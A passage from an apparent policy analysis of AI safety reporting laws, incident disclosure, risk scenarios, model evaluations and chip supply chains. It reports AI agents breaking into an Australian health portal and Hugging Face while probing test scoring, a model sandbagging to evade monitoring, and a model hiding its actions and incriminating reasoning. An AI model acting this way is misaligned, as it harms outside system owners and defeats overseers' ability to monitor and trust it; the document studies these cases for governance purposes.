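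The EU's equivalent is the Model Report, which developers of models with systemic risk prepare under the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission published the Code in 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign can use the Code to show compliance with the AI Act.

| Item | SB 53 transparency report | EU Model Report |
|---|---|---|
| Main reader | The public | The EU's AI Office; the public gets a summary where this helps to assess or reduce the risks |
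| Description of the model | Languages and types of output | Architecture, training, abilities and behavioural tendencies |
| Use | Intended uses and restrictions | Past and expected use, including work on other models |
| Risk assessment | Summary of the assessments and their results | The risks identified, the analysis and evidence, and the mitigations |
| Decision to release | No separate item | Why the remaining risks are acceptable, and what would change that judgement |
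| Outside evaluators | How far they were involved | Their reports, where available, or the reason for having none |
| Later changes | New report for a substantially modified version | Updated report if the original justification no longer holds |

The main difference is in the row on the decision to release. Under SB 53, a developer could report that it had tested whether the model could help with biological weapons, that the model had scored below the company's threshold, and that two outside groups had taken part. A reader would know the result but not why the company chose that threshold. The Model Report has to give the reasoning, including the conditions under which it would fail, so a reviewer can check months later whether those conditions have arisen.

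California's required report has the advantage of being public, apart from redactions, so an academic who distrusts a developer's test of biological risk can say so in public. The European document is fuller but goes to officials. A good framework would combine the two by making the developer publish its reasons for releasing a model and send the supporting detail to a regulator.

The Code and SB 53 cover internal use in little detail. The Model Report must mention a model's use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models, but Charnock and colleagues point out that neither framework specifies what information about internal deployment a developer should disclose.

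### After release

When the model breaks into a system in September, the developer has to work out whether this is a "critical safety incident". California and Illinois define the term in the same way, and it covers four situations:

- someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
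- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The first three clauses all require harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model and nobody had yet been hurt, the theft would not fit the definition. Only the deception clause covers incidents that have not yet injured anyone, and it applies only when the developer is the target.

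In California, a developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of "discovering" it. In Illinois, it must tell the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours of learning enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. When there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, both states require the developer to warn an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

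The states' reporting periods differ in when they start as well as in how long they last. If engineers have good reason to suspect an incident on 3 September but confirm it only on 24 September, the Illinois report is due on 6 September. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident on 24 September, which would make its report due on 9 October.

The California report is short. It gives the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. CalMatters (2025) reported that the public cannot obtain these reports through records requests. Instead, the state must produce an anonymised, aggregated report for the legislature and governor each year from 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

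### The Medicare case

A 2026 case shows how much these definitions leave out. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents released to the Australian parliament, the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI later told the government that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

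OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* counts 84 days from the intrusion to that email, and OpenAI had known about the intrusion for at least 29 days by then. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the case public two weeks after the email and said he was deeply disappointed by the delay.

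SB 53 was in force throughout, and OpenAI is a large developer based in California. This analysis assumes that the agent ran on a frontier model. Nobody stole the model's weights, nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The deception clause doesn't fit either, because the published accounts describe the agent getting past the portal's defences but don't mention it deceiving OpenAI. OpenAI called the work an internal evaluation, but that alone would not have exempted it, because the exemption covers only evaluations designed to provoke deception, and this task was about medical spending.

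The intrusion was therefore not a critical safety incident under California's statute, and no reporting deadline began. This is odd, because the statute lists unsupervised cyberattacks among the causes of catastrophe. The agent appears to have carried out something of that kind on a small scale, and an early reporting system ought to collect such warnings.

The table shows what would have followed if each rule had applied and OpenAI had known enough on 12 August to start the clock.

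| Rule | Does the case qualify? | Clock starts | Deadline | Who hears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | No | On discovery | 27 August | Office of Emergency Services |
| Illinois, had it been in force | No, same definition | On reasonable belief | 15 August | State emergency agency and attorney general |
| EU Code of Practice | Doubtful: it covers serious cybersecurity breaches, but this was an internal model and the victim was outside the EU | When the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | 17 August | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
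| OpenAI's own framework, had it existed | Yes | When staff flag the case | None fixed | The public, and affected parties where OpenAI decides to notify them |

OpenAI's email came later than every date in the table. But even prompt reporting might not have helped Australia. The California and Illinois reports go to state agencies, which may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Neither law lists foreign governments as recipients or imposes a general duty to notify a system's owner when a model breaks into it.

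The reports on internal use could also have missed the case. OpenAI would have had to mention it in a quarterly summary only if it came up in an assessment of catastrophic risk. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose recent incidents involving internal models, but their definition covers models that do privileged tasks, and this agent was looking up medical spending. The definition also covers models that carry out evaluations, but this agent was apparently the one being evaluated. A framework that borrowed their questions would need to extend them to models in training and testing.

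On 16 September, six days after the email, OpenAI announced a voluntary scheme that is much broader than the statutes. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, any employee can flag behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, whether or not it hurt anyone. Safety staff then establish what happened, what remains unknown and whether it affected outsiders. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, with no fixed date for complex cases.

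According to Tom's Hardware, cases that affect a third party go on this slow track, with an initial notice "as soon as possible". These cases take longer to investigate, and a hasty announcement can expose a weakness before the victim has fixed it. Still, the people who most need to know get the weakest commitment on when they will be told. The first six reports, published the same day, did not include the Medicare case.

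OpenAI's judgement about what to disclose has also been unreliable. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring of 2026 and that the company chose not to disclose it. OpenAI later said that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders made them public. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have also reported incidents months after they happened.

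OpenAI has since apologised to Australia. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company accepts that it should have responded better and offers to help work out how developers and governments should identify and disclose such incidents. It also promised money for Australian cyber defences and a local response task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026).

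### What a full incident report contains

The best example so far of a detailed public account concerns an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's agents broke into the platform's systems during a test between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and METR and the research group Redwood also published reports.

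METR's investigation covers matters that a short statutory notice would probably omit. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It also concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. If agents attack outsiders because they are trying to do well on a test, preventing further attacks requires the developer to change how it builds and scores tests, and other developers with similar tests should check theirs.

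An outside investigator also makes the account more credible, because OpenAI had an interest in how the incident was described. Unlike the Medicare case, the Hugging Face case may qualify as a critical safety incident. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the agent tried to hide its actions, but the clause would apply only if the agent deceived OpenAI and showed materially increased catastrophic risk.

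The detailed reports appeared 37 days after OpenAI traced the attack to its agents. No developer could produce reports like these in 72 hours, and most would struggle in 15 days. California and Illinois let a developer amend its first report when it learns more, but don't require it to. A framework should require a brief notice first and a full report later, with a deadline for each. The full report would give the timeline, the model and its safeguards, the number of agents, the systems and people affected, the probable cause, what the developer has changed, and what it still doesn't know. It can leave out technical steps that would help someone repeat the attack.

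### What a framework would need to say

A framework would cover the Medicare case only if it defined an incident by what the model did. It could, for example, require a developer to report whenever its model gains access to someone else's system or non-public data without their permission. The rule would apply in training, testing and ordinary use, with no minimum level of harm.

One obvious objection is that there could be too many incidents to report each one in full. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, and if one run in a million involved an unauthorised entry, each billion runs would produce a thousand incidents. Developers could notify every affected party individually, publish full reports only on the serious cases, and publish quarterly totals for the rest, including failed attempts. The totals would also help indicate how often models misbehave, which OpenAI warned against judging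 from its six reports.

The framework must also specify who receives the notice. OpenAI emailed a Services Australia address meant for tip-offs from the public, which the agency checked once a day. Almost 36 hours passed before anyone read the email. The agency took the portal offline only on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard on the 19th. Australia was responsible for that part of the delay. A developer should therefore notify the system's owner and the national cybersecurity agency at the same time, through a contact that someone monitors around the clock, and keep trying until it gets a reply.

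Publication should come after that notice, and the victim may want it to come much later. According to Information Age, Australian government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready, and a Services Australia official planned to seek OpenAI's agreement not to publicise it without mutual consent. A short delay gives the victim time to repair its system, but a victim with an open-ended veto could bury an embarrassing case. Security researchers commonly give the owner of faulty software a fixed period, often 90 days, before they publish. A framework could set a shorter period for intrusions by AI agents, because the developer can stop its own agent and the victim mostly needs time to fix the vulnerability.

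Finally, every deadline in the table depends on when the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI recorded the intrusion 55 days after it happened, which would have broken none of these rules, and a company that never searched its old logs would never have had to report anything. A developer should therefore have to state how often it searches its logs for unauthorised access, what share of runs the search covers, and how long it took to detect each incident it reports. OpenAI did search its old logs, and punishing it for the late discovery while ignoring companies that had not searched would discourage future reviews.

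## Building and assessing catastrophic-harm scenarios

No frontier model has yet been recorded causing a catastrophe of the size the laws define, so a developer reporting on that risk has to describe unprecedented events and estimate how likely they are. It does this with scenarios, which describe how a particular model could lead to a particular harm. A good scenario is specific enough for an outsider to disagree with it.

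### From a dangerous ability to a scenario

Developers usually start from a model's abilities. If tests show that a model is good at finding flaws in software, for instance, the developer concludes that it might be dangerous. In risk management, such an ability is only a risk source. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) use the standard terms, in which a source can give rise to an event, the event has consequences, and controls make the event less likely or less harmful. They find that many developers' safety frameworks concentrate on what models can do or tend to do, and pay less systematic attention to how people get access to a model and what they can connect it to.

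A catastrophic-harm scenario can depend as much on what users can access as on what the model can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model released in two configurations. Fable, the general-use version, has additional safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A test of the underlying model would give the same result for both configurations, but their harm scenarios would differ.

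A scenario that a developer can report needs six elements. The example in the table is invented.

| Element | Question to answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source of harm | Which ability or tendency of the model is dangerous? | It finds unknown flaws in software |
| Actor | Who causes the harm, and with what skills and money? | A criminal group with ordinary skills |
| Pathway | What has to happen, and in what order? | The group chooses a water company, breaks in, reaches the control systems and cuts off a million people |
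| The model's contribution | Which step gets easier, and compared with what? | Breaking in, for which the group would otherwise have to hire a specialist |
| Safeguard | What could stop the model from helping? | The model refuses, a filter blocks the request, or the developer closes the account |
| Remaining risk | How likely is the harm with the safeguards in place? | A yearly probability, with a range |

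The actor can also be the model itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which explains the company's precautions for its model GPT-6 Astra, considers both malicious users and unauthorised actions that the model takes without a malicious user. The two cases need different safeguards, because refusing harmful requests does not prevent an attack that nobody requested. OpenAI points out that unauthorised actions are a danger during development as well as after release.

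Developers can look for scenarios by working forwards from an ability or backwards from a harm. Working backwards can reveal causes that no test was designed to find. Records of past incidents are of limited help. Ziosi and colleagues note that voluntary incident databases may contain the cases that attract the most attention rather than the most likely or severe ones, and no database covers unprecedented events.

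The model's contribution is the hardest element to determine because it depends on the comparison used. Established safety-critical industries estimate risk before and after safeguards. Many AI developers instead report marginal risk, the difference from some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' baselines include human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model, and a competitor's model.

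A baseline that moves can hide a growing risk. Suppose that each new model is 10 per cent riskier than the one before, and the developer considers 10 per cent acceptable. After ten releases the risk is

1.1^10 ≈ 2.6

times the original, although every release passed. European transport regulation also compares new systems with existing ones, but it requires them to add no risk at all, so the increases can't accumulate. AI developers could avoid the problem by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as what the same attacker could have done without any frontier model.

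### Could developers share scenarios?

Companies that report on climate change seldom write their own scenarios. The TCFD asked them to test their strategies against different climate scenarios, and many use reference pathways from the International Energy Agency or the Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and supervisors. A pathway describes how emissions, energy use, carbon prices and other factors could develop over several decades, and the company works out how its business would be affected. If the carbon price in a pathway is $150 a tonne in 2035, a cement maker that still emits a million tonnes a year would pay $150 million that year. Readers can compare companies that used the same pathway, but the TCFD let companies choose, so rivals may have used different ones.

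This works because a single cement maker hardly affects the climate, so the people who write the pathway don't need to know anything about the company. A frontier developer's model, however, is part of the scenario. The chance that criminals shut down the water company depends on how good the model is at breaking in and how well its safeguards hold. The attackers will also adapt to the safeguards. And a scenario with enough detail to calculate with may help them.

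Bank stress tests are a better precedent. A central bank gives every large bank the same hypothetical recession, and each bank's losses depend on the loans it has made. A shared AI scenario could fix the attacker's skills and money, the type of target, the size of the harm, and how often such attacks would succeed without AI. Each developer would then estimate how much its model helps the attacker and how much of that help its safeguards prevent. Because every developer would use the same baseline, none could make its model look safer by comparing it with a more dangerous one.

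The existing public scenarios don't show what one developer's model contributes. Ziosi and colleagues cite exercises by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but these are too broad because they describe whole futures for society, ranging from the gradual adoption of AI to global catastrophe.

If developers all used the same scenarios, they would be tempted to build safeguards for those cases and neglect the rest, and every developer would overlook any danger the scenarios left out. A framework could reduce both problems by changing some of the scenarios each year and requiring each developer to add at least one of its own. The published scenarios would be only about as detailed as the table.

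### Testing the model

A capability test gives a model a set of tasks and scores the results. It is easy to repeat and shows whether one model is better than another at a particular kind of work. But as Ziosi and colleagues stress, it measures what a model can do, not the risk it poses. The score can also be too low if testers allow the model less computing time, fewer attempts or worse tools than its eventual users will have. Small changes in the wording of a task can also alter the result.

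A test score can be too high if the model saw the answers in training. OpenAI faced this problem with Astra, which scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The company therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far less text.

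Another difficulty is that a test can't measure further improvement once a model gets a perfect score. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi complains that Anthropic's tests of how well its models work autonomously have reached this point, and that the company is now "going on vibes". Judgement is better than a useless score, but it is harder for outsiders to check.

Models may also deliberately underperform on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being caught. OpenAI had mostly instructed the model to behave this way, and found that it generally respected safety restrictions more than its predecessor did. Still, a low score on a dangerous task is now weaker evidence of what a model can do than a high score is.

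In red-teaming, people or other models deliberately try to get past the safeguards. This produces examples of failure, which the developer can then fix, and sometimes a failure rate. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts would work is

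1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59

Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also uses filters and watches accounts for suspicious behaviour, so 59 per cent isn't an estimate of how often attackers will succeed. It does show why readers can learn little about risk from a refusal rate unless the developer also reports how quickly it notices someone who keeps trying.

Red-teaming that finds nothing is hard to interpret too. Statisticians have a rule of thumb that if an event never occurs in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. After 3,000 unsuccessful attacks, one attack in a thousand might still work. The rule assumes that future attacks resemble the tested ones, but real attackers look for methods the testers missed.

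### Testing people who use the model

A randomised uplift trial directly measures whether a model makes people more successful at something dangerous, which neither of the other kinds of test does. It gives some people the model and compares their results with those of people without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory.

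The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they made was a kind commonly used in gene therapy. The researchers who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

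Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed the three central tasks, the trial's main outcome. Chance alone could well produce a difference this small. With so few successes, however, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it.

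Other results favoured AI slightly. In the cell culture task, which involves keeping human cells alive and growing, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group did better at 21 of them. But both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, and the AI group became less convinced during the trial that the models were helping.

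After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. Given the data and the model's assumptions, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95 per cent credible interval). This estimate is less reliable than the main outcome because the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

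A developer could put this figure into a scenario. Suppose that, without AI, a certain kind of biological attack would succeed 0.01 times a year, or once a century. This baseline is invented. If the uplift applied to the whole attack, the extra risk would be

0.01 × (1.4 − 1) = 0.004 events a year

The interval gives a much wider range.

| Uplift | Events a year | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
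| 0.74 | 0.0074 | −0.0026 |
| 1.4 | 0.0140 | +0.0040 |
| 2.62 | 0.0262 | +0.0162 |

At the bottom of the range, AI makes the attack less likely, for example because it gives novices bad advice. It is therefore uncertain whether AI raises or lowers the risk, although the probability that it raises the risk is about 85 per cent in the pooled model. The expected harm is still large. If an attack killed 10,000 people, the central estimate would mean 40 additional expected deaths a year, and the top of the range would mean 162.

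The calculation has a more serious flaw than the wide interval, which is that the uplift comes from single tasks and an attack is a sequence of them. The invented baseline could come from 20 attempts a year, each with four steps that have a 15 per cent chance of success:

20 × 0.15^4 ≈ 0.01

If AI multiplies the chance of success at one step by 1.4, the attacks become 1.4 times as frequent. If it multiplies the chance by 1.4 at all four steps, they become almost four times as frequent (1.4^4 ≈ 3.8), or about one every 26 years. If there is a further step that novices can't do at all, even with AI, help on the other steps makes no difference. If AI encourages twice as many people to try, the attacks become twice as frequent even if nobody's chance of success improves.

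The trial itself shows no sign of this multiplication. Three central tasks, each with an uplift of 1.42, would give 2.9 if the effects multiplied, but the pooled model's estimate for completing all three is 1.32. One likely reason is that people who succeed at one task tend to succeed at the others. The participants also didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one continuous project, as a real attacker would. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Their participants were novices, and the models are now more than a year old.

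### Estimating what nobody can test

Nobody can run a trial of a complete attack, so some numbers have to come from experts' opinions, a method researchers call expert elicitation. It can cover any question, including how many people would attempt an attack and how many would give up, but the answers may be badly wrong.

Hong and colleagues' study provides an unusual chance to check predictions against results. Before the results were known, specialists and people with good forecasting records predicted that AI would more than double the share of participants completing the central tasks, from 12 per cent in the internet group to 27 per cent in the AI group. Both groups did much worse than predicted, and AI made no detectable difference. The researchers' own planning assumptions, 18.8 and 40.4 per cent, were even further off. The errors didn't all exaggerate the danger, since novices without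 AI were much better at cell culture than the researchers had expected.

One wrong forecast doesn't discredit expert elicitation, and often there is no alternative. A developer that uses experts should at least publish the spread of their answers and ask them some questions that a trial will soon settle. Readers would then know from the experts' accuracy how much to trust them on questions that can't be tested.

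Quantitative risk models combine such estimates with test results. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method by Murray and colleagues that breaks a representative scenario into a sequence of events and estimates how each would go without AI. The method then uses test scores to estimate how much an AI model changes each of these estimates, and combines the results into an overall risk. Researchers have applied it to nine kinds of cyber risk. It adapts techniques from industries such as nuclear power, where engineers have traced chains of failures for decades.

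The four-step attack is a very small model of this type, and it shows how errors grow. If the chance of success at each step could be anything from 10 to 20 per cent, the number of attacks a year is between

20 × 0.1^4 = 0.002 and 20 × 0.2^4 = 0.032

A twofold range at each of four steps becomes a 16-fold range overall. Nuclear engineers can narrow such ranges with records of how often pumps and valves fail. AI developers have few comparable records for their safeguards, many of which are new. A model with uncertain numbers is still useful because critics can replace an estimate they don't believe and see whether the conclusion changes.

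A safety case sets out the whole argument in words, with evidence for each claim. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is organised in much the same way. Its chapter on misalignment in high-stakes settings describes the danger and the specific pathways to harm, then makes eight main claims. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not noticed is "very unlikely". Another is that if such misalignment exists, catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The chapter also lists ways the argument could be wrong, including that the models may be better at recognising tests than Anthropic believes. An earlier Anthropic report uses similar headings for each danger, which makes it easier to see what has changed.

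The argument is easy to follow, but the words make it hard to tell how much risk remains. A reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 per cent, and "somewhat likely" to mean 70 per cent, gets

0.01 × 0.3 = 0.3 per cent

for the chance that the misalignment exists and the mitigations don't hold. With 5 per cent and 55 per cent, both defensible readings, the result is 2.25 per cent, more than seven times as much. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the range of probabilities it attaches to each phrase, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does.

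Another of the eight claims is that the "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that Anthropic has considered enough ways for things to go wrong. Everything else depends on this claim, and no experiment can prove it. The best test is for outsiders to look for a pathway to harm that the report left out. The chapter includes Claude's review of the assessment. Claude is Anthropic's own model and may well find mistakes, but its review would be worthless if it were secretly misaligned.

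### How scenarios become thresholds

Developers decide in advance which abilities would make a scenario credible and which safeguards a model with those abilities would need. Before each release, they can then check whether the new model meets these thresholds, rather than rebuild every scenario. Two announcements from September 2026 show how this works.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with making known weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with making new ones. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and releases it with the expanded biological safeguards already used for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. It rules out CB-2 because Opus 5.5 differs only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still has several of the weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying in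 that model, which limit its ability to replace scarce human experts.

Comparing a new model with the last one saves work, but it can let a slowly rising risk go unnoticed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, also relied on a comparison, in that case with Fable 5. If each model differs "only modestly" from the last, a series of models could reach the threshold without any single step looking important. To guard against this, Anthropic would have to measure every model against the threshold as well as its predecessor.

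The wording of the threshold can change too. According to *Claude Opus 4.8* by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), Anthropic's threshold for danger from new weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help threat actors" and now covers models that could "functionally substitute for scarce human expertise". Mowshowitz considers the new threshold strictly harder to reach, and therefore a weakening of Anthropic's policy. He also objects that the system card called the change a clarification. He is right that the new threshold is harder to reach, because a model that greatly speeds up a team of competent biologists without replacing a world-class specialist would meet only the old one. Anthropic might have good reasons to think that the specialist is the bottleneck, but a reader who sees only "CB-2 not reached" wouldn't know that the threshold had changed.

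For AI research, Anthropic looks at whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its development work. It says its internal measures show no such doubling and that external testing was consistent with this. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the outside evaluators that tested the model before release. The system card rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", whereas in July Anthropic described the alignment risk of Fable 5 as "very low". The change suggests that the company has become less confident, but without numbers outsiders can't tell by how much.

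OpenAI's announcement went the other way. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, a threshold in its safety framework for cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that it had. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- it can find unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems, and turn them into working attacks, without human intervention;
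- it can plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack against well-protected targets from start to finish, when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's explanation of its finding matches the first condition. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that let it run commands on the host computer. It also found several flaws in a well-protected operating system and used them to go from an ordinary account to full administrative control. This evidence is narrower than the condition, which covers "many" systems and flaws of every severity. OpenAI evidently decided to treat the model as Critical without waiting for a demonstration on each kind of system. That is sensible, because waiting for complete proof would mean applying the safeguards too late.

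In the weeks before this conclusion, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened and tested the safeguards. When it announced the designation, it said that only a small group of testers would have the advanced cyber abilities at first, and it judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. One piece of evidence was a test designed to tempt models to attack the surrounding computer systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of runs that imitated the original test environment, and Astra never did. But OpenAI also found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it, which makes good behaviour in a test somewhat less reassuring.

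Outsiders should find the Astra designation easier to believe than the Opus 5.5 one. A single working attack can show that a model is dangerous, but showing that it isn't requires evidence that nobody could get the dangerous result with any tools or prompts. Crossing a threshold also brings delays and restrictions, so a company usually has a commercial reason not to report it, although it may like customers to hear how powerful its model is.

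| Finding | What an outsider can check | What an outsider has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 has not reached CB-2 | Whether the threshold describes the right danger, and whether its wording has changed | That the tests drew out the model's full ability, and that its weaknesses would really stop an attacker |
| AI has not doubled Anthropic's pace of development | Whether outside evaluators agree | The company's internal measures |
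| Astra is Critical for cybersecurity | Two unknown flaws that Astra used in a test, once the software's maintainers confirm them | The attacks on the browser and operating system, until someone else reproduces them |
| Astra's safeguards are sufficient | Whether new jailbreaks work on the public version | The set of attacks behind the refusal rate, and the judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable |

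The two flaws that Astra discovered and used during the test built from recent V8 flaws are the best evidence in the table. OpenAI says it is reporting them to the maintainers, which will let people outside the company confirm that they were real and previously unknown. Biological findings can't be checked as safely, because publishing proof that a model can help design a weapon would spread the knowledge. Readers therefore have to rely more on evaluators who have seen the evidence.

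Outsiders can see a developer's choice of threshold without secret information, so a framework should make changes to it easy to notice. A developer that rewrites a threshold could publish the old and new wording side by side and report the next model's result under both. If Anthropic had to do this for CB-2, readers would learn whether Opus 5.5 stayed below the threshold because of its weaknesses or because of the new wording.

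## What developers depend on for chips, cloud and power

Frontier developers write their own software, but they buy or rent nearly everything it runs on. Their direct suppliers (tier 1) include cloud companies and chip sellers. Those companies have their own suppliers (tier 2), and the chain continues back to the makers of factory machines and chemicals. A developer usually has contracts only with tier 1, but a failure further back can also leave it without chips.

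### The layers of the supply chain

An AI chip begins at a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. There, machines from the Dutch company ASML use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print circuits onto silicon wafers coated with light-sensitive chemicals. A packaging plant then joins the processor to high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed it data quickly. The finished chips go into servers in a data centre, which needs a grid connection or its own power plant.

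The market shares in the table are rounded estimates for 2025. The replacement times are rough because they depend on how much spare capacity exists when a supplier fails.

| Layer | Main suppliers | Concentration | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, Google; newer firms such as CoreWeave, Nscale and Lambda | The top three receive just over 60% of spending on cloud infrastructure | Months if someone has spare capacity; one to three years for a new site |
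| Chip design | Nvidia, Google (with Broadcom), Amazon, AMD | Nvidia's chips provide well over half of the AI computing power sold | Months to adapt software to another chip; two to three years to design a new one |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC, far ahead of Samsung and Intel | TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips | One to two years to redesign a chip for another foundry; about four years for a new factory |
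| Packaging | TSMC; also ASE, Amkor and Intel | TSMC packages most leading AI chips | One to two years |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | These three make nearly all of it, and SK Hynix about half or more | About a year to approve another maker's memory; two to three years for a new plant |
| Lithography machines | ASML | The only maker of EUV machines | Probably a decade or more |
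| Materials | JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo (light-sensitive coatings); Ajinomoto (insulating film) | Japanese companies make most EUV coatings, and Ajinomoto nearly all the film | One to two years to test a substitute, if one exists |
| Electricity | Local utilities and grid operators; GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries for large gas turbines | Usually one grid per site; three companies make most large turbines | Several years for a large grid connection or a newly ordered turbine |

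A new chip factory can take more than four years to go from announcement to volume production, even when the company already knows how to make the chips. TSMC announced its Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024.

Having several suppliers in one layer of the supply chain protects a developer less if they all depend on the same company in the next. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia and AMD. It wrote its own software to spread work across them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026). If Nvidia raises its prices or Amazon delivers late, Anthropic can move some work to other chips. But TSMC makes the main processors for all four companies, so an earthquake that closed its factories would interrupt supplies from all of them.

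Failures also take effect at different speeds. A data centre that loses power and has no backup stops immediately. If TSMC stopped production, the chips already in data centres would keep working, and the developer would mainly lose the new capacity it had counted on for the next few years. That would still be very serious for a company growing as fast as Anthropic.

### Anthropic's account of its suppliers

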